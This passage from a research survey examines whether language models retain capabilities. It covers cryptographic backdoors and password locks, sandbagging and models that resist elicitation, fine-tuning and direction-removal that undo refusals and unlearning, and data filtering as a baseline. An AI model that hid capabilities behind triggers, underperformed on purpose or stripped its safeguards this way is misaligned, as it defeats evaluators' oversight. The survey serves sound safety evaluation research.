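One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The altered classifier checks its input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the backdoor activates, and otherwise the classifier behaves exactly as before. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if they can read all the weights, though they might notice the signature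 check.

Their other main construction hides the backdoor itself from people who can read the weights, but it applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of hiding to neural networks in general, provided that the developer obfuscates every network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it does what it does, without changing what it does.

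| Construction | What is infeasible without the key | Assumptions | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Finding any input that triggers the backdoor | One-way functions exist | A separate theorem covers gradient descent |
| Simple networks with random features | Telling from the weights that there is a backdoor | Certain lattice problems are hard | Left as an open question |
| Obfuscated networks | Telling from the weights that there is a backdoor, or making a new trigger from old ones | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Not covered by the main theorem |

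A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and Kalavasis and colleagues note that all cryptographic constructions rest on the assumption that some problem is hard. They extend their method to language models by also assuming there is a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

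These theorems are about changing a model's output, but someone could use the same idea to hide a capability. Suppose a developer joins a strong chemistry model to a weak one and adds a signature check that decides which of them answers. No feasible search over prompts would find a valid signature. But the strong model's weights would still be in the file, and anyone who could read and change the weights might bypass the check. Preventing that would also take something like obfuscation.

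Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that has an extra layer, gives the same outputs, and never changes under gradient descent, the method behind ordinary fine-tuning. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change to it would affect the error. In the converted network, a slight change to any one weight has no effect, so the weights stay the same. A standard LoRA adapter wouldn't train either, because its first update depends on the same information. But a tester would probably notice that fine-tuning on any task did nothing, and the theorem doesn't cover other changes, such as adding noise to many weights at once or removing the extra layer.

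A lock can at most make a capability take as much fine-tuning to unlock as it would take to teach to a model that never had it, because someone with an unlimited fine-tuning budget could replace all the weights. With a lock that strong, the two models would be equally hard to train for anyone without the key. On the existence reading, only the locked model has the capability. On the findability reading, neither has it until someone learns the key, and then the locked model gains it without any change to its weights.

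Ordinary training probably can't create a lock of this strength. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only from examples labeled by whether they contain the trigger. If the model can learn to recognize the trigger this way, a tester with as many labeled examples can learn to recognize it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the tester both succeeded when the trigger followed a simple secret rule, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

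This result doesn't help a tester find the first working trigger, and it doesn't cover locks that someone writes directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues as an example of a key hidden this way.

### How far locked models resemble ordinary ones

Researchers know what a password-locked model can do, so they can check whether an elicitation method finds all of its capabilities. They can't check this on an ordinary model, because nobody knows everything it can do. If a method fails on locked models, testers have good reason not to trust it on other models. Success is less informative, because a locked model may be unusually easy to unlock.

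Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons for this. Their models were trained to do the task well when they saw the password, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. The lock also followed a simple rule, whereas an ordinary model's performance can depend on its prompt in more complicated ways. And the weak answers came from a model that had learned to imitate the strong one, so some of them were successful and reinforcement learning could build on those. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. A model might also resist the training meant to reveal its capability. Jang and colleagues demonstrated this with models they had built to resist such training.

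Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate underperformance. An ordinary model that fails at chemistry may know many of the facts but have had little practice at combining them. It then has no finished skill for a password to bring out, and one demonstration may not be enough. So even though a single example can unlock a password-locked model, a model doesn't necessarily lack a skill just because one example fails to bring it out.

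### Choosing a reading

A developer testing a model that it trained itself can mostly rely on whether an unlocking change can be found. If nobody deliberately locked a capability, nobody starts out knowing how to unlock it, so a search by a strong team is a reasonable guide to what weaker searchers will find. The developer needs a larger margin for error if the weights are published.

Someone testing another company's model can't make the same assumption. If the company built in a lock, it has always had the key and can give it to anyone, so a tester's failure to find the key is no evidence about what the company or those people can do. The tester should therefore count a capability as present if an unlocking change exists, whether or not the tester can find it. Prompting can't settle whether one exists. Fine-tuning on good examples of the suspected skill is a much better test, though it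 could fail against a cryptographic lock. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could instead demand proof that the training ran as specified, including that its random numbers were really random.

A programmer choosing a coding assistant should care whether an unlocking change can be found with little effort, because a prompt that would double the model's score is useless to someone who would never think of it. A scientist studying what a model learned in pretraining should care whether such a change exists at all, and can use a password that unlocks the capability if they have it.

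A model's behavior in ordinary use depends on how often ordinary inputs contain the trigger. A password of ten random tokens will almost never appear by accident. But a lot of software indents text by two spaces, so people could unlock a model like Oak every day without knowing it was locked.

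## Capabilities that return after safety training or unlearning

Researchers build password locks to test elicitation methods, but developers also suppress capabilities in released models through safety training or unlearning. A little further training often restores the lost performance. Almost everyone agrees on how to interpret this for refusals, but it is harder to interpret for unlearning.

### Refusals

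In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer requests it normally refused. Tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggest that little had changed two years later. The paper tested eight versions of Llama 3 that various groups had trained to refuse harmful requests, and changes to the weights or hidden states could undo the refusals in all of them. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such safeguards, notes that removing them is becoming easier, even though researchers have proposed dozens of defenses in recent years.

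Nearly every position in this debate implies that these models could answer even while they refused. Ten fine-tuning examples are too few to teach a model chemistry, and they fit within any budget that a reachability definition is likely to set. People who count only what a model can do without changes to its weights can usually point to a prompt that gets around the refusal, and Harding and Sharadin don't count a refusal as a failed attempt. The main exception is Harding and Sharadin's hypothetical model whose safety training is so effective that no prompt could get it to try.

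Safety training can also leave unwanted behavior that standard tests don't detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of good assistant replies. Afterward the models behaved well on the usual test questions, but harmful answers came back when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as Python code. This result concerns tendencies more than capabilities, but a capability that seems to be gone might also return under prompts that the tests didn't include.

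### What unlearning changes

Unlearning is supposed to go further than safety training by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, so that an attacker who gets around its refusals gains nothing.

Researchers usually measure this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published with an unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Jang and colleagues note that the public version has 3,668 questions, with 1,273 about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and the rest about chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the set asked about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the dangerous material. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. A high score is less informative, because a model may know many separate facts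 but be unable to combine them into a plan. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. They found that two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy.

Their method is now known as RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It fine-tunes the model on two collections of text, a forget set about the hazardous subject and a retain set of harmless material, and tries to make this quantity small:

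Loss = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) is the hidden state that the model produces for hazardous text at a chosen layer, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push the hidden state along u. The first term moves the hidden state toward a meaningless target, which leaves later layers with little usable information. In the second term, h(x_r) and h₀(x_r) are the hidden states that the fine-tuned and original models produce for harmless text, so this term preserves the model's other behavior. α balances the two terms. The first version, which Li and colleagues called CUT, derived the direction by comparing prompts that described the model as a novice and as an expert, instead of choosing it at random.

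The original method lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's average on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues argued that the method had done more than hide the knowledge, because linear probes on the hidden states did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automatic search for jailbreak prompts on a larger model, Yi-34B. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned one.

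Neither result shows much about what remains in the weights. A probe can detect only what the model computes for a particular input. If RMU scrambles the hidden state as soon as a hazardous subject comes up, the weights that store the facts could be intact without affecting anything the probe reads.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

If an unlearned model's score recovers quickly when it is fine-tuned on the removed material, the model might simply be learning the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem.

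They begin by defining removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, pretraining would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights it leaves behind would have been the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, where θ is the trained weights, U the unlearning process and Y the true answer:

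I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos became King of Spain doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man was released. They apply unlearning to all the facts, divide them into sets T and V, then fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. T doesn't contain the answers to the test, so any answers the model recovers must have been in its weights.

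Unlearning may teach a model a general habit of not using facts of a certain kind. If so, retraining it on some of those facts breaks the habit and makes the others available too.

Each of their datasets had 785 questions in five groups of 157. They retrained the model on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth, then repeated the experiment with a different test group. Three datasets covered things Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they had deleted questions that resembled each other or tested skills. For the fourth dataset, they invented people and birth years and fine-tuned the model on them. They used plain sentences for unlearning the facts but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

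They tried RMU and two other methods. One trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, and the other trains it on wrong answers. They summarized the results as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (score on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (score on V of the original model after retraining on T)

Retraining the original model on the same 628 multiple-choice questions is an important control, because anything they teach about the format would help both models.

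For everything learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as unlearning took away no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep. Retraining brought back most of the historical dates even after Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still be in place.

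Deeb and Roger checked whether the retraining questions revealed the test answers by retraining a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. Its score on the test group rose to 31.2% at best, so the questions revealed little or nothing. They also tested a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, while preserving its knowledge of other invented birthdays. Its score on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought the score on the rest back to 83%. The test can therefore detect facts that remain in a model even when unlearning suppresses only some people's birthdays.

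The test doesn't always recover unlearned information. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, not far above what guessing would give. The third, RMU, left the birthdays easy to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, which makes them easier to erase. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more effective than it is. The low recovery rates also depended on the details of the dataset. An earlier version had accidentally given a few names two different birthdays, and with that version the test did recover the information.

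For real facts, nobody can be sure the two sets are fully independent. Retraining on hundreds of historical dates might make a model somewhat better at estimating others, but the effect would have to be very large to explain recovery on this scale. The test also doesn't suit skills, because retraining on half the programming examples may restore performance on the other half by teaching the model to program.

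### Recovery from ten examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning directly with safety training. They used the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a version they made with another unlearning method called NPO, and a version that they trained to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. They then fine-tuned each on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material. These are the scores on WMDP's biology questions:

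| Model | Before the ten examples | After the ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | Not tested |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Safety training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Scores on MMLU changed by less than two points, and training on 1,000 examples completely restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models. Before this extra training, the safety-trained model did as badly on the hazardous-knowledge test as the two unlearned models, so the test score alone doesn't show which treatment a model has had. RMU hid the knowledge better in one respect, since reading off the best answer at an intermediate layer gave the right answer to about half the questions in the safety-trained model but did little better than guessing in the RMU model. However, the RMU model recovered the most after training on ten examples. Łucki and colleagues also restored its full score without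 changing any weights, by removing certain directions from its hidden states.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how closely the retraining text must relate to the removed material. They retrained unlearned models on general, publicly available text that didn't directly answer any of the test questions. The models then answered 70 WMDP questions without multiple-choice options, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In one case, the average score was 5.92 for the original model, 1.67 after unlearning and 5.2 after retraining.

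In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. Next they retrained it on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony", so the retraining data never included "Mark". "Mark" came back more often when the pair had appeared more times in the original data. After 17 steps of retraining, it returned in every test if the pair had appeared seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and never if only once. Retraining on women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and retraining on gibberish did so in 9%.

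So the facts most strongly linked to other facts return most easily. This might explain why Deeb and Roger had trouble recovering invented birthdays, which have no such links, but they didn't test that. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead argues that harmless text restores removed knowledge mainly because of similar syntax.

Whether a capability appears to return also depends on the test. Hu and colleagues found that retraining easily restored RMU models' performance on multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't get the models to complete sentences on the removed subject. A model that picks the right option out of four may still be of little use for explaining the subject.

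### Comparing methods

Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 11 ways of getting the knowledge back. Five of these searched for prompts and six changed the hidden states or the weights. The table gives results for four of the methods on WMDP's biology questions, with a score out of ten for general conversation:

| Method | After unlearning | After the most effective change to the model | Conversation score after unlearning |
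|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step was enough to raise the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as the best prompt search on 64 of the 65 models tested, so testers have good reason to fine-tune even when outsiders will only be able to send prompts.

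This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Some of the fine-tuning used papers whose content the unlearning was meant to remove, and those papers were also a source for the test questions. Some of the improvement may therefore have been new learning, although it would be surprising if a model could learn the subject in 16 steps.

Tamper Attack Resistance was the only method that held up well, and it left a model that could barely converse. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same problem. In its tests, RMU models regained about 27 points after retraining, while some others regained little because unlearning had damaged them too badly to work properly. A low score after retraining is therefore meaningful only if the model still does other things well.

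Two more papers from February 2026 reached similar conclusions about the methods they tested. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known methods it tested prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. The attacker trained the model on 1,020 biology questions and tested it on 255 others. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that neither its new method nor earlier ones withstood fine-tuning. However, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps control of the weights, so it could reapply the unlearning with little compute after each customer's run.

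### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a capability can be removed from small models with less compute than pretraining again would take. They train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Because the new model receives none of the old model's weights, any capability that unlearning hid but did not remove should not carry over.

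Lee and colleagues trained two student models to imitate a teacher that knew only English. One student started from the weights of a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean in equal amounts, and the other started from random weights. By the end, both matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues then trained the students on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster. The other took about as long as the teacher did. The same thing happened with models that knew multiplication and division as well as addition and subtraction.

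This is some of the clearest evidence that two models can behave alike but retain different capabilities. It also shows that even thorough training of a model's outputs may not remove a capability from its weights.

In practice a developer wouldn't have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used models that had been through ordinary unlearning. Students that started from random weights and imitated these models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models themselves, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. To save computation, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

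θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

The method replaces a fraction α of the old weights with random noise N, scaled by β, and then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. A larger α makes the capability harder to restore but lengthens the imitation training. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as robust as one pretrained again without the unwanted material, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation.

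The method worked less well on WMDP. With Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed relearning in every test but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that they trained the student too little, on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They may be right, but testing this would require a longer training run. The method makes most sense for developers who already plan to distill a model to make it smaller and cheaper to use.

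### Newer methods and harder-to-reverse changes

Xiao, Xu and colleagues offered an explanation for the failures in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). A model's hidden states vary much more along some directions than along others. The directions with the most variation carry what many texts have in common, and those with less carry details of particular texts. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the hidden states along the dominant directions, and that retraining reverses these changes first. Their approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses is:

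Share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it will have reversed only 2.3% of the change along a direction with one-hundredth of the variance.

They therefore strip out the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, which shifts the changes into the minor ones. They combined this with two earlier techniques and put Llama 3.1 8B through Deeb and Roger's test. Here are the scores on the facts left out of the retraining:

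| Facts | Original model | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after | New combination, before retraining | New combination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Historical dates | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The new combination also did less damage to the model's MMLU score, which stayed within 1.3 points of the original 65.1%, while RMU lowered it by at least eight points. Much of the combination's resistance to retraining comes from one of the earlier techniques, which filters the dominant directions out of each weight update. In cybersecurity, adding that filter to the basic method reduced the score after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%, and adding the new step reduced it to 31.6%. Without the filter, the new step helped only a little.

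These results are much better than Deeb and Roger's, but the facts may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place, because retraining on some would then do nothing to recover the others. Xiao and colleagues deliberately put the changes into directions specific to particular texts, so we would expect the same low scores if the facts were still present but each was blocked separately. An attacker without the answers would have trouble recovering the facts in either case, so the distinction may matter little for security, though it matters a good deal for deciding what the weights contain. Xiao and colleagues focused on relearning attacks and left some other ways of recovering knowledge, such as clever prompts, to future work.

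In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reported that adding a new term to NPO, an unlearning method, prevented Zephyr-7B from regaining biological knowledge that it could regain after NPO alone. Earlier defenses of this kind have often failed when other researchers tried more learning rates. Deeb and Roger, for instance, recovered the knowledge from a model designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

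### What faster relearning shows

Psychologists faced the same problem long before there were language models. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and then learned them again. Relearning took less time, so something must have stayed in his memory. He measured it by the savings:

Savings = (cost of first learning − cost of relearning) / cost of first learning

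If a list took 20 minutes to learn at first and 12 minutes the second time, the savings are 40%.

The measure is easy to apply to neural networks because training steps can be counted. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies it to speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, as children adopted abroad do. These models still had an advantage when they returned to the first language. Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned models also relearned how to count a's faster than models that had never known how.

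Savings in relearning time alone don't show which knowledge survived unlearning. Suppose a model with no knowledge of biology needs 1,000 training steps to learn a dangerous subfield, while a model that has been made to unlearn the subfield needs only 100. The savings are 90%. But if a model that knows general biology and has never seen the subfield needs 150 steps, most of the head start comes from biology that nobody wanted to remove. Compared with that model, the savings are only 33%.

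*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, by Zhou (2026), separates these two sources for single facts. Zhou invented 576 facts and trained a small Qwen model on them in three ways. The model learned the correct answer for some facts and a wrong answer for others. For the rest, it saw the same names and possible answers but never the connection between them. It then trained on thousands of other facts, which made it partly forget what it had learned. When Zhou taught it the correct answers, it relearned the facts it had once known faster than it learned those for which it had seen only the names and possible answers. Having learned a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice at answering the question doesn't explain the difference.

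The advantage was real but small, with relearning taking about 18% fewer updates than learning a new fact. The forgetting was also incomplete, as the model still slightly favored the correct answers it had once learned, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. Without similar controls, an evaluator who saw a fact return 18% faster than expected in a real unlearned model would not know how to interpret the result.

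The unlearning studies differ in whether related knowledge could explain the recovery. In Deeb and Roger's test, the speed of relearning doesn't matter, because a model can't use general knowledge of history to work out exactly when something happened if the options are only a few years apart. Lee and colleagues compared two students that both knew English, so knowing English can't explain why only one of them learned Korean quickly. Che and colleagues' comparison has no such control. Their models kept their general knowledge of biology, which could account for part of their quick recovery when the retraining text came from the removed papers.

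Slow relearning also doesn't settle whether a model lost the knowledge. Some defenses make fine-tuning less effective, so a model with one could need thousands of steps before it can use knowledge it never lost.

### One model, several verdicts

The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on biology before unlearning, 29.9% after it, and 61.6% after ten examples that didn't cover the hazardous subjects. People who agree on all of these numbers would describe the middle model differently:

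| What someone counts | Does the unlearned model have the knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Whatever a small change unlocks | Yes |
| Only what the unchanged weights can do | Yes if 50% is good enough, not shown if the standard is 60% |
| The computation inside the model | Yes if it only has to be in the weights, no if a probe has to find it in the hidden states |
| How large a change is needed | No verdict, but the change is small |
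| What a particular person could unlock | Yes for someone who can fine-tune the model, less clearly for someone who can only send prompts |

This is an easy case for supporters of reachability definitions, since almost any limit on fine-tuning allows ten examples. It also easily meets the Codex definition's requirement that fine-tuning add nothing new, because the examples left out the hazardous material.

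People who count only what a model can do with its weights unchanged need a prompt that brings the capability back. Łucki and colleagues used an automatic search to find a string of text that, placed before any question, raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. Li and colleagues' earlier search had found nothing, so in 2024 someone who held this view could reasonably have changed their mind within a few months about whether the model had the capability. Harding and Sharadin would also count the recovery after ten examples as indirect evidence that the unlearned model had the capability.

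Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability requires a linear readout to find the correct answer at some layer. Linear probes on models unlearned with the original version of RMU did little better than guessing, so by that definition the models have lost the capability, even though ten examples bring it back. This seems to be a weakness in the definition. It works well when fine-tuning adds a wrapper after the old computation, but RMU interferes with the computation earlier, so there is no answer for the probe to read.

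If the retraining uses the removed facts themselves, a reachability definition that limits only the number of examples would still credit the unlearned model with the knowledge. But we could no longer tell whether the retraining taught the model anything without comparing it with, for example, a model trained without the material.

Lee and colleagues' student that started from the bilingual model gives nearly the same outputs as their student that started from random weights, so someone who counts only what the unchanged weights can do has little reason to say that either knows Korean. Under a reachability definition with a suitable limit, only the first knows Korean. The second would count only if the limit were high enough to allow teaching Korean to a model that had never learned it.

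## Comparison with models that never saw the material

If a model that has unlearned a subject regains it after 50 steps of retraining, and a similar model that never saw the subject needs 350, the first model kept much of what it had learned. If both need 50, the retraining is no evidence that the first model kept anything. A claim that a capability is absent therefore needs a baseline, a model with the same design and training method whose data lacked the relevant material. Researchers make one by data filtering, which removes the material before pretraining.

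### Unlearned and never learned

The figures of 50 and 350 steps come from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Anthropic. They pretrained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried several ways to keep biology out. A weak filter dropped the articles that Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They trained another model on everything and then used RMU to make it unlearn biology. After that, they fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained on all of Wikipedia.

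| Model | Steps to catch up | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The unlearned model's savings, by Ebbinghaus's measure, are 86% relative to the strictly filtered model and 85% relative to the weakly filtered one. The weakly filtered model was trained on the articles on medicine and chemistry, so knowledge of neighboring subjects can't explain why the unlearned model learns the material faster. This comparison is better evidence than quick recovery alone that RMU leaves knowledge in the weights.

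The model in the last row was trained on the biology articles. Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of the network before training, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Text labeled as biology can change only the reserved weights. Some of the other text is processed with those weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them, and the rest trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

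The masked model took as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered one, so there was no sign in this test that it had kept any biology knowledge. But masking also made the model slightly worse in general, by about as much as losing 5% of its training computation, and a weaker model may learn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early enough to be equally weak. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model did about as well as the weakly filtered one, so general weakness may partly explain why it relearned as slowly as the strictly filtered one.

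Masking works better than filtering when some text is unlabeled. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish were left unlabeled. With the reserved weights removed, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on much larger language models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. A list of terms flagged documents that might concern hazardous biology, about 8% of the pretraining set, and a classifier could then restore the harmless ones. One filtered model was trained without any of the flagged documents. For another, the classifier restored documents only in the last 50 billion tokens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

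Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that knows nothing about the subject could do far better than the 25% expected from guessing. Before testing their models, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and on unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

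The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, the researchers had applied circuit breaking, the technique behind the stronger password locks, to the unfiltered model. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with safeguards of this kind. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is good evidence of a real difference, because a model can't learn hazardous biology from text about other subjects.

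Filtering didn't help when the information was in the prompt. On 1,000 new questions, the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit-broken models did poorly even with the passage, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. The filtered models' success shows that they could still understand and use such a text. Under Barnes's rule about prompts, it doesn't show that they had the knowledge, since the passage would have helped a person too. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could also read it without the model.

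They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost under $100 in chip time if suitable training text is available. The text may cost more, since WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could pay for both.

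### How clean the baseline is

A filtered model is a good baseline only if the filter worked. Anthropic's first published attempt at filtering had a modest effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared pairs of models trained with and without that text. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. Either the filter had missed a lot, or the models could answer many of the questions from harmless text or by eliminating poor options. They left testing how well the effect survives fine-tuning to later work.

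Filters usually accept or reject whole documents, but an acceptable document can contain a few sentences of unwanted material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) mention that GPT-2 was meant to be trained on English text but learned some basic French, because English pages sometimes quote French phrases. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a proxy for a dangerous subject. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but was never trained to predict them, and in the other, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

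Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering the figure was about 1/30. Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to an unfiltered model and measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with the original, using the learning rate that worked fastest for each. The last column gives the unlearned model's savings against each baseline:

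| Baseline | Text needed, compared with the RMU model | Savings of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 1.5 times as much | 33% |
| Medical tokens readable but not trained on | 3 times as much | 67% |
| Medical tokens replaced | 13 times as much | 92% |

The unlearned model is the same in every row, but the estimated share it kept of what relearning requires goes from about a third with the first baseline to nearly all with the last. Without the stricter filters, a tester could easily have taken RMU for a fairly thorough method.

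### What a model can work out from the rest

Even with a perfect filter, a model could recover some subjects more easily than others. If a developer removed every multiplication problem involving 37 but left the rest of arithmetic, a good model would probably still get 37 × 24 right. But if the developer removed every mention of one person's telephone number, the model couldn't work it out from the remaining text.

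Real subjects fall between these extremes. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, leaving out some topics. One model, trained without the category "A Deadline or Time Limit", predicted those stories as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training. Most of what helps a model predict a story about a deadline also helps it predict any other story.

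Roland and colleagues also compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on more realistic subjects, including cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The gap between them widened as the models grew. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which it can get from any text, while a larger one also learns details found only in the text that was filtered out. If so, a filter with little effect on a small model could still affect a large one considerably.

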